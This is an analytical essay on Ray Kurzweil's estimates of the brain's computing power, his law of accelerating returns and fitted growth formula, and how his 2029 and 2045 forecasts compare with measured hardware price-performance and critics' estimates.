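# Ray Kurzweil's brain-compute estimates and the law of accelerating returns

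## What Kurzweil predicted and how the argument is built

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who built early machines for reading print aloud, recognizing speech and synthesizing music, and later worked on AI at Google. His two best-known forecasts are that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that a "singularity" will come around 2045. He now describes the singularity as people merging with AI and expanding their intelligence a millionfold.

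Kurzweil developed the forecasts over 25 years, in three books and an essay. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains the first version, with separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the long essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he explained why he expected technology to keep speeding up and offered a formula for the growth of computing. He reused that material in a bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he dated the singularity to 2045. He restated the case in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), after the arrival of large language models.

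For both dates, Kurzweil starts by comparing how much computing a human brain does with how much computing a given sum of money buys.

### Units, exponential growth and Moore's law

Kurzweil measures computing speed in calculations per second (cps), where a calculation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. He does not fix what counts as one calculation or how precise it must be, so his figures do not convert exactly into floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual modern unit, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. For the years from 2000 onward, for example, he counts the simpler calculations that take place at the connections of a neural network, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimates that this choice shifts his projected dates by about six years.

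An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The number 10¹⁶, which recurs throughout Kurzweil's work, is a 1 followed by 16 zeros, or ten million billion. An estimate of 10¹⁴ is two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, smaller.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A machine that starts at one unit of speed and gains one unit a year reaches 21 units after 20 years. If its speed doubles every year instead, it passes one million units. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time. Kurzweil complains that other forecasters project the current pace forward in a straight line because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view.

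Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential growth to argue that brain estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. If computers double in speed per dollar every year, they would match the brain a little over three years later if it needs ten times more computing than estimated, and ten years later if it needs a thousand times more. The delay depends on the doubling time, however, and with a doubling every two years, the thousandfold error would mean a delay of 20 years.

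Moore's law is the most familiar exponential trend in computing. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling the density of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months, as Kurzweil recounts in *Scientific American*'s *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). Moore's law describes transistors in one industry, not speed or cost. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, which he often states per $1,000. He expected Moore's law to run out by about 2019 and other kinds of hardware to continue the price-performance trend. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools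 for the next.

### The chain of argument

Put together from the books and the essay, the argument has five steps:

1. The human brain does a certain amount of computing, which Kurzweil puts at 10¹⁶ cps or slightly more.
2. The price-performance of computers grows exponentially, and did so before anyone had invented the transistor.
3. A $1,000 computer therefore matches the brain's raw speed in a year that one can calculate, around 2020.
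4. The software of intelligence follows about a decade later, in large part because researchers learn to copy the brain's design. This gives human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil's marker for it is a demanding Turing test, in which judges who question an AI and some humans by text cannot tell which is which.
5. Machines go on getting faster and more numerous until their combined computing dwarfs that of all human brains, which gives a singularity in 2045.

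Anyone who accepts Kurzweil's brain estimate and growth rate has to accept the year he calculates for brain-level hardware, within the errors in each. Human-level AI does not follow in the same way, and Kurzweil acknowledges this. In the 2001 essay he calls brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software as the more controversial part.

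The gap between the hardware match and human-level AI also leaves room in the forecast for hardware delays. In the Scientific American article, Kurzweil expects the software to be largely ready by 2029 and the average personal computer of that year to equal 1,000 brains, roughly the result of ten further annual doublings. If the match came in 2025 instead of 2020, a $1,000 machine would still have the speed of 16 brains by 2029 at the same growth rate. The 2029 date therefore depends much more on the software being ready on time than on the exact year of the hardware match.

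The 2045 prediction again rests mainly on hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets the date in his chapter on computing capacity, before the chapter on software. He bases it on the combined output of all machines, so it can come before the year when a single $1,000 computer matches all human brains on Earth combined. He put that later milestone at about 2050 in the text of the 2001 essay and at 2055 in the Scientific American article. Unlike the earlier steps in the argument, this one also assumes that once the software exists, intelligence increases in proportion to computing.

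### The dates in each text

| Text | Brain estimate | $1,000 computer matches it | Human-level AI | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | About 2020 | 2029 | No date; humans and machines have merged by 2099 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | About 2020 (text); 2023 (formula) | No year alongside the hardware dates | Definition without a year |
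| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10¹⁶ cps | About 2020 (text); 2025 (chart); 2023 (appendix) | 2029 | 2045 |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Not part of the opening chapter's forecast | Not part of the opening chapter's forecast | 2029 | About 2045 |

The 1999 book gives no date for a singularity. Its forecast chapters jump from 2029 to 2099, and Kurzweil places the merger of humans and computers in 2099. The table slightly simplifies the book's hardware forecast. Kurzweil writes that a $1,000 computer will match the brain by around 2020, but in the chapter on 2019 the matching machine costs $4,000 in 1999 dollars. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, the $1,000 version would arrive in 2021. Kurzweil also expected widespread but unconvincing reports of computers passing the Turing test by 2019. By 2029, he expected computers to pass it routinely, though people would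 still argue over whether machines were the equals of humans.

Press accounts sometimes misreport this first version. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, writes that Kurzweil theorized in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, with technology capable of a trillion operations per second. In the book, a trillion cps is the predicted speed of a $1,000 personal computer in 2009, according to the chapter summaries on the bookseller Fishpond's site. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 20,000 times higher.

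Kurzweil gives different years for the hardware match even within single works. In the 2001 essay he lists 2023 as the result of his formula, but a few paragraphs later he writes that personal computers will reach the capacity of one brain "by around 2020", and adds that this agrees with his earlier predictions. His formula puts a $1,000 computer of 2020 at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cps, some 6 percent of his brain estimate. The 2020 date looks like a holdover from the 1999 book. The 2005 book gives about 2020 in the text, 2025 from the chart of computing growth and 2023 in the appendix.

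At one doubling a year, computing power grows by a factor of 32 between 2020 and 2025, so a machine could fall far short of Kurzweil's 2020 forecast and still meet the one for 2025. Of the years he gave, 2023 is the easiest to hold him to, because he published the equation behind it.

The later dates barely change. A timeline of his forecasts in the German trade publication Computerwoche has machines matching human intelligence "in range and subtlety" in 2030, one year off the usual date, and the singularity in the usual 2045. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that he had consistently predicted a passed Turing test by 2029 since 1999, which matches the texts. This consistency is further evidence that he did not derive 2029 by adding a fixed delay to a calculated hardware year.

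### What Kurzweil means by "singularity"

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil traces the word "singularity" to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who in 1993 linked it to the arrival of entities more intelligent than humans. Kurzweil himself defines it as technological change so fast and deep that it forms "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He says the rupture exists only from the viewpoint of people with today's minds. Mathematically, growth stays finite and the curve has no break.

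In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He also expected people to escape the limits of their biological bodies and brains. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, treats this as Kurzweil's addition to Vinge's idea.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil now defines the singularity as people merging with AI, which he expects to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". He expects nanotechnology to make this possible by connecting the neocortex, the part of the brain most important for higher thought, to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. He uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor for how hard such a change is to comprehend with present-day intelligence.

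Merger with machines was already in the 2001 essay, so the 2024 definition changes the emphasis more than the doctrine. It does change what would count as success. Enough data centers running capable AI could satisfy the 2005 definition without connecting any brains to computers, but the 2024 definition requires working connections, a separate technology with its own obstacles. The 2024 increase is also a thousand times smaller, because making every human mind a million times more powerful would increase total human intelligence a millionfold, compared with the billionfold figure of 2005.

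Another meaning of "singularity" has become common in 2026. Kahn reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have all said that the singularity has begun. Kahn describes it as a turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up, and Clark cited Vinge for a similar definition. This is close to what Kurzweil meant in 2001, but it is much easier to meet than either definition he dated to 2045, so the executives' statements do not show that his singularity has come early.

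### Kurzweil's position in 2026

Kurzweil still stood by both dates in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, an article on the Hungarian news site itmania.hu. The article takes much of its detail from the 2024 book, so it is only modest evidence that he recently reaffirmed them, but nothing he has said since suggests he has changed his mind.

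His activities since then fit the 2024 definition. In the same month he joined Subsense as an adviser, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. The company is developing a brain-computer interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles and needs no surgery. In November, in remarks printed in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil described AI as "a way of us expanding who we are" and said the expansion would be exponential, but gave no dates.

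Kurzweil said in 2024 that his 2029 date put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp", because the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached that date by May 2022 and had at times since moved as early as 2026.

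## How much computing the brain does

Kurzweil has estimated the brain's computing speed in two ways. In 1999 and 2001 he multiplied the number of connections between neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, by how often each connection could operate. In 2005 he started from computer programs that imitate small parts of the brain and scaled up the computing they required to the whole brain. The totals he published, 2 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), differ by only a factor of two. This agreement means little, however, because the 2005 calculations gave only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ cps, which Kurzweil then raised to 10¹⁶.

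### Counting connections

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and passes signals to other neurons at junctions known as synapses. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumes that the brain does most of its calculating at these connections, and he multiplies three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

He calls this total "conservatively high".

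Some other counts of neurons and synapses are close to Kurzweil's. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher who criticized Kurzweil's estimate in a 2015 blog post, gives 86 billion neurons, compared with Kurzweil's 100 billion. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, about two to three times Kurzweil's 10¹⁴.

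The 200 calculations per second are harder to defend. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives a neuron's reset time as five milliseconds, which limits it to 200 spikes per second, so his figure is close to a neuron's maximum rate. AI Impacts uses an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. At those rates, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections would handle 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ signals per second, 100 to 2,000 times less than his total.

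A computer simulating the brain might still have to work at the higher rate. A program that recalculates every connection every five milliseconds does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second even when most neurons are silent, though one that calculates only when a spike arrives does far fewer. Kurzweil's phrase "conservatively high" is therefore fair for this factor. But he also allows only one calculation for each signal at each connection, and by 2005 he thought an accurate copy of a neuron would need about a thousand.

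### Scaling up from simulated regions

*The Singularity Is Near* estimates the brain's computing from functional simulation, which reproduces what a brain region does without copying every neuron and connection. Kurzweil compares this with experimental artificial pancreases, which measure glucose and release insulin without needing to simulate each insulin-producing cell. If a program does a region's job as well as the region itself, the computing it needs is a rough measure of the region's computing. Dividing that figure by the region's share of the brain gives an estimate for the whole brain. Kurzweil does this for three regions.

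Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated that the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at a million points in the visual image ten times a second. Robot vision programs, which Moravec had spent decades developing, needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil's version of the calculation divides the weight of the brain by the 0.02 grams of neurons that process images in the retina. This gives a factor of 75,000 and a total of 7.5 × 10¹³ instructions per second, which he rounds to 10¹⁴.

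For hearing, Kurzweil relies on Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote programs that imitate parts of the human auditory system. The programs' tasks include locating a sound, partly by measuring the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10¹¹ cps. Kurzweil writes that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplies by 1,000 and again gets 10¹⁴ cps. If the true share is larger than 0.1 percent, the same method gives a lower total.

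The highest estimate comes from the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated a patch of 10⁴ cerebellar neurons using about 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ cps per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁵ cps.

| Region | Speed needed | Neurons in the region | Speed per neuron | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
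| Retina | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10 | Size or weight | 10¹⁴ |
| Sound localization | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ or more | 1,000 or less | Share of neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| Patch of cerebellum | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10,000 | Number of neurons | 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil then adopts 10¹⁶ cps, 10 to 100 times more than these results, because research into how the brain works was at an early stage. He gives no calculation for this margin. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix where he sets out his growth formula, also uses 10¹⁶.

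### Do the three regions support one another?

Kurzweil argues that similar answers from different regions corroborate the method. The three calculations are partly independent, since different researchers worked on different tasks, but their similarity depends heavily on how he scales them up. Moravec writes that the retina has about 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total. If Kurzweil had scaled the retina by number of neurons, as he did the other two regions, he would have reached 10¹² cps, a hundredth of his estimate. Leaving out the retinal neurons that only capture light would close part of the gap. Even so, computing per neuron varies about a thousandfold in the table, and the change of scaling method hides this variation.

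Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, spread over 100 billion neurons, allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate applies instead to very efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time.

It is also doubtful that these regions are a fair sample of the brain. Kurzweil could use them only because engineers understood them well enough to imitate them, and the functions that engineers master first may be the ones that need the least computation. None of the three calculations covers language, planning or abstract reasoning. A region may also do more than the program that imitates it. If the neurons that locate sounds have other functions too, Watts's program reproduces only part of what they do.

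The cerebellum contains about three quarters of the brain's neurons, according to Dettmers, and Kurzweil notes that it repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. A small patch of it could therefore represent most of the brain's neurons quite well. It would still be a poor guide to the neocortex, which has fewer neurons but, as Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book, plays the biggest role in higher-order functions.

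### Copying a particular person's mind

Kurzweil still uses the connection count in the 2005 book, but for "uploading" a particular person, with that person's memories, skills and personality. He expects that this may require a computer to simulate individual neurons and even parts of neurons. He thinks functional simulation is enough, however, to reproduce human intellect and emotional intelligence in general.

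For this he again assumes 10¹⁴ connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, which gives about 10¹⁶ signals per second across all synapses (2 × 10¹⁶ before rounding). He then allows about 10³ calculations for each signal, to capture the complex ways inputs interact inside a neuron. The result is 10¹⁹ cps, which he treats as an upper bound.

In 2001 Kurzweil counted each of those signals as one calculation and gave the total as the brain's capacity. In 2005 he used the same multiplication only as an intermediate step toward a number a thousand times larger. He based his estimate for ordinary human-level intelligence, 10¹⁶ cps, on the regional simulations plus a margin. Both texts include a figure of roughly 10¹⁶, but the second doesn't confirm the first, because Kurzweil used a different method to estimate a different thing.

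### Kurzweil's lower figures

Kurzweil has since moved toward the bottom of his 2005 range. In a Q&A on his website, he writes that the 2005 book derived a speed of about 10¹⁴ cps and used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ "to be conservative". His account omits the cerebellum result of 10¹⁵ cps.

The 2024 book puts the brain at 10¹⁴ cps, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review by a blogger who spent much of a career making code run faster. The reviewer adds that if 10¹⁴ is too low, Kurzweil expects computers to be powerful enough soon afterward to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

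The new number equals Moravec's estimate, so Kurzweil has in effect removed the safety margin he used in 2005. It also makes his hardware forecast easier to fulfill, because the computer needs only a hundredth of the power. A fair test of whether a $1,000 computer matched the brain on schedule would therefore use the 10¹⁶ or 2 × 10¹⁶ that he attached to the forecast when he made it.

Kurzweil gave a still lower number in a Science Friday radio interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He estimated that matching people would take about a trillion calculations per second (10¹² cps) and said this would happen in 2029. He more likely meant a trillion cps per dollar, which comes to 10¹⁵ cps for $1,000 and is within his earlier range. He had just said that the latest hardware provides 135 billion cps per dollar, so if 10¹² cps were enough for a whole brain, less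 than eight dollars' worth of that hardware would already do.

### Processing inside neurons

Dettmers argues that Kurzweil's estimate is far too low because it treats the brain as a set of connections that carry spikes and ignores most of what happens inside each neuron. His main example is dendrites, the branching fibers that receive a neuron's inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which may amplify signals on neighboring branches and may or may not cause the whole neuron to fire. Dettmers writes that when models include these spikes, a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network with two processing layers. The chemicals that neurons release can also set off chains of protein reactions and switch on genes, which changes how the cell responds later.

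He thinks discoveries like these raise estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. He considers his estimate a minimum because it leaves out most protein and gene activity. He concludes that a singularity this century is unlikely.

Dettmers's criticism applies best to the 2001 count and is weaker against the 2005 book, where the 10¹⁶ figure comes from functional simulation and the 10¹⁹ figure already includes a thousandfold allowance for complex interactions within neurons. Some of Dettmers's inputs are also hard to reconcile. He puts the adult brain at about 10 trillion synapses, or fewer than 120 per neuron, but gives averages of at least 5,000 per neuron for both the cerebellum and the cerebrum.

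The disagreement is about whether a machine has to reproduce the processes inside neurons to perform as well as a person. Dettmers shows that neurons do much more than pass on spikes. Some of that activity may matter for thought, while some may keep the cell alive or do something a computer could do with less computation. Kurzweil holds that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive.

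Dettmers also argues that a simulation that merely reproduces the brain's electrical patterns is poor evidence about AI, while one that could also recognize images would be useful. By that standard, two of Kurzweil's examples, Moravec's edge detection and Watts's sound localization, are the right kind of evidence because both concern programs that do a recognizable job, though these jobs are very small compared with everything a brain does.

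### Memory and communication

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also estimates how much memory a computer would need to hold what a person knows, since it could match the brain in calculations per second and still have too little. He estimates that an expert masters about 10⁵ "chunks" of knowledge, such as the roughly 100,000 board positions familiar to a top chess player. If professional knowledge is 1 percent of everything a person knows, the total is 10⁷ chunks. He allows 10⁶ bits per chunk, based on his experience building pattern-recognition systems, so a human memory comes to 10¹³ bits, or a little over a terabyte. He estimates that a copy of every connection in the brain would take 10¹⁸ bits.

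Other estimates are much higher than Kurzweil's 10¹³ bits for functional memory. Moravec assigns one byte, or eight bits, to each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which is 80 times as much. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Izhikevich was modeling neurons, which is more demanding than functional simulation, but his experience shows that memory can run short before computing speed does.

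Computers also have to move data between their parts, which counts of operations leave out. AI Impacts estimates the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a supercomputer can follow the links in a large random network. It counts each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed link. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The fastest supercomputer on this measure in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the range.

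The calculation repeats Kurzweil's old connection count with more synapses and a realistic firing rate, so it has some of the same weaknesses. It ignores communication within neurons and assumes that one spike carries about as much information as one step along a link. But AI Impacts gives good reasons to expect communication to be a bottleneck. The group estimates that the brain spends at least 10 percent of its energy on communication, and as computers grow, the number of connections they need rises faster than the number of processors.

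### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance:

- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modeling the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Kurzweil's connection count is a simple version.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Kurzweil did in 2005.
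- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's principle, so a limited energy budget puts a ceiling on computing.
- The communication method draws on how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Joe Carlsmith finds mechanistic estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

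Carlsmith puts less weight on the functional method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computing it would take to fully reproduce what the retina does. Some newer neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence. His range therefore supports the size of Kurzweil's estimate more than the method Kurzweil used to reach it in 2005.

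Kurzweil's cps can be compared only roughly with FLOP/s. *Will our children become cyborgs?* notes that on an older mainframe, moving a number might take one clock cycle and adding two numbers might take six. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cps is roughly ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and his 2024 figure of 10¹⁴ cps is roughly a tenth of it. Both lie within the plausible range, but 10¹⁶ is the safer choice for a forecast that depends on sufficient hardware.

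Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to speak with him may have leaned toward low estimates. His figures assume a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. His upper figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s is 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cps, but annual doublings would close that gap in about 17 years.

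## The law of accelerating returns and the $1,000 computer

Kurzweil expected growth in price-performance to keep accelerating. Under the formula he published in 2001 and 2005, $1,000 of hardware would provide about 10¹⁶ cps in 2023. By his later count, the best hardware of that year provided about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps, roughly 80 times less.

### Better tools and successive S-curves

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes a second feedback loop in addition to the one from better tools. He says that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and the growth rate itself rises.

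Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and levels off near the technology's limits. He calls each such technology a paradigm and counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When one levels off, another takes over. Critics of exponential forecasts often mention rabbits, which multiply in a new habitat until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own accumulated tools and people's ingenuity in changing markets, which are far harder to exhaust.

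A series of S-curves produces steady exponential growth only if each new paradigm arrives on time and improves as fast as the last. The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil lists possible successors to the integrated circuit but gives no reason to expect them to improve at the old rate. Tyler Emerson, a reader who defended Kurzweil in an online discussion of the 2005 book, answered that the growth had already lasted a century through several changes of hardware, so doubters needed extraordinary evidence. Another reader pointed out that many things continue for hundreds of years and then stop. The four successful changes of paradigm count in Kurzweil's favor, but they are a small sample, and he identified them in hindsight.

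Kurzweil's one forecast of a new paradigm taking over, that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips in the 2010s, has not come true so far. Chipmakers still use silicon integrated circuits, and much of the recent gain comes from designing them specifically for AI. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar. Price-performance therefore kept growing without the new paradigm. Kurzweil defines a paradigm so loosely, as "a method or approach to solving a problem", that it would be hard to disprove a claim that AI chips are the sixth one.

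### The equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil turns the feedback into a small mathematical model. V is computing speed per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes price-performance proportional to knowledge. The second makes the rate at which knowledge grows proportional to price-performance. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

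Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that they also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The last line has an exponential inside another exponential, which is why he calls the growth double exponential. The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of price-performance halves.

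Kurzweil presents the first two equations as observations, but he doesn't measure knowledge (W) or give it a unit. Without a separate measure, the first equation in effect defines W as whatever rises in step with price-performance. The second then assumes exponential growth instead of explaining it. He can observe only the speed and cost of past machines and annual spending on computing, which he put at about a trillion dollars in 2005.

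A small change to the second equation can produce a very different forecast. If dW/dt = Wᵃ and a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil works through this case and rejects it because matter and energy appear to be finite. He does not consider values of a below 1, for which the percentage growth rate of knowledge falls as knowledge accumulates. If a is ½, knowledge grows with the square of time and takes longer to double each time. Adding exponentially growing spending to this version restores exponential growth, because the extra money offsets the rising difficulty of making progress.

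The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found good evidence of rising difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020): doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Kurzweil's model, 18 times the resources should make growth 18 times faster, yet the pace of Moore's law stayed roughly constant. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because independent improvements in circuits, processors and algorithms multiply one another's effects. Improvements may combine this way once engineers have them, but Bloom and his colleagues measured the effort needed to find them. Their result suggests that the exponential trend depends on a growing research effort and would slow if that effort levelled off.

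### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's numerical forecast comes from a curve he fitted to historical machines. For the 2001 essay he plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where constant exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upward. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966 and every year by the time he wrote. He matched the points with this formula:

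log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 2023 the exponent is 1.23, and 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 should buy about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ cps. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Year | Formula's cps per $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
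| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 years |
| 2020 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |

The formula has the same mathematical form as the model with growing spending, but growth in spending does not explain its numbers. In the model, the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending, whereas in the formula it rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2 percent a year. If spending had grown that slowly to reach a trillion dollars a year in 2005, it would have been nearly 280 billion dollars a year in 1900, when the industry consisted of mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. The formula is best treated as a curve drawn through past data, with no theory that would justify extending it.

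### How the formula did after 2005

Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, after adjusting for inflation. That means computing per dollar doubled about every 16 months, the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. The formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about 20 times larger. The remaining fourfold difference comes from the starting point, since his newer figures imply about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ cps per $1,000 in 2005, a quarter of the formula's value. This is partly because he now uses 2023 dollars, which buy less.

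His figure for 2023, about 130 billion cps per dollar, appears to describe a Google chip for running neural networks. The appendix to his 2024 book runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that also finds Kurzweil's data two orders of magnitude below his forecast. Google rented out the TPU v5e instead of selling it, so any price is an estimate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, uses a price of $4,730 and a speed of 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 83 billion per dollar. The same speed at a price of about $3,000 would give Kurzweil's figure, so he was probably counting 8-bit operations too.

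Eight-bit numbers have only 256 possible values. Many earlier computers worked with much longer numbers, so the long-term chart probably overstates the progress of modern chips, whose arithmetic is easier. This doesn't make the comparison with the formula unfair, because Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onward already assumed the undemanding calculations of neural networks, the kind the TPU v5e performs.

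Epoch AI's data avoid part of the precision problem by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. For $1,000, that is 7 × 10¹³ and 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. The best value in the data is Google's TPU v6e, at 4.5 × 10¹⁴. That figure is based on roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, more than 100 times higher than even this chip. A complete $1,000 machine would do worse, because Epoch AI uses peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the computer.

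Whether the hardware has matched the brain therefore depends on which of Kurzweil's estimates one uses. $1,000 worth of AI chip reached his 2024 estimate of 10¹⁴ cps in about 2023, on schedule. It still has only a few percent of the 10¹⁶ cps he specified for the forecast in 2005. If price-performance doubles every 16 months from his 2023 figure, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps in about 2031. If it improves at the average rate Epoch AI measured, that will happen in about 2034.

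Kurzweil's prediction in the main text of the 2005 book is more cautious than his formula. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, while the formula gives 2026. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months, it would reach that level in about 2036, so the prediction in the text may be only a few years too early.

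### Is growth speeding up?

Price-performance has plainly grown exponentially for a long time. The evidence that its doubling time keeps shrinking is much weaker. Several groups have measured the trend, using different machines and different definitions of performance:

| Measurement | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1940–2002 | About 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per dollar | Long-run trend | 1.7 years |
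| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s per dollar | Long-run trend | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit FLOP/s | 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
| Kurzweil, best machines | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years |
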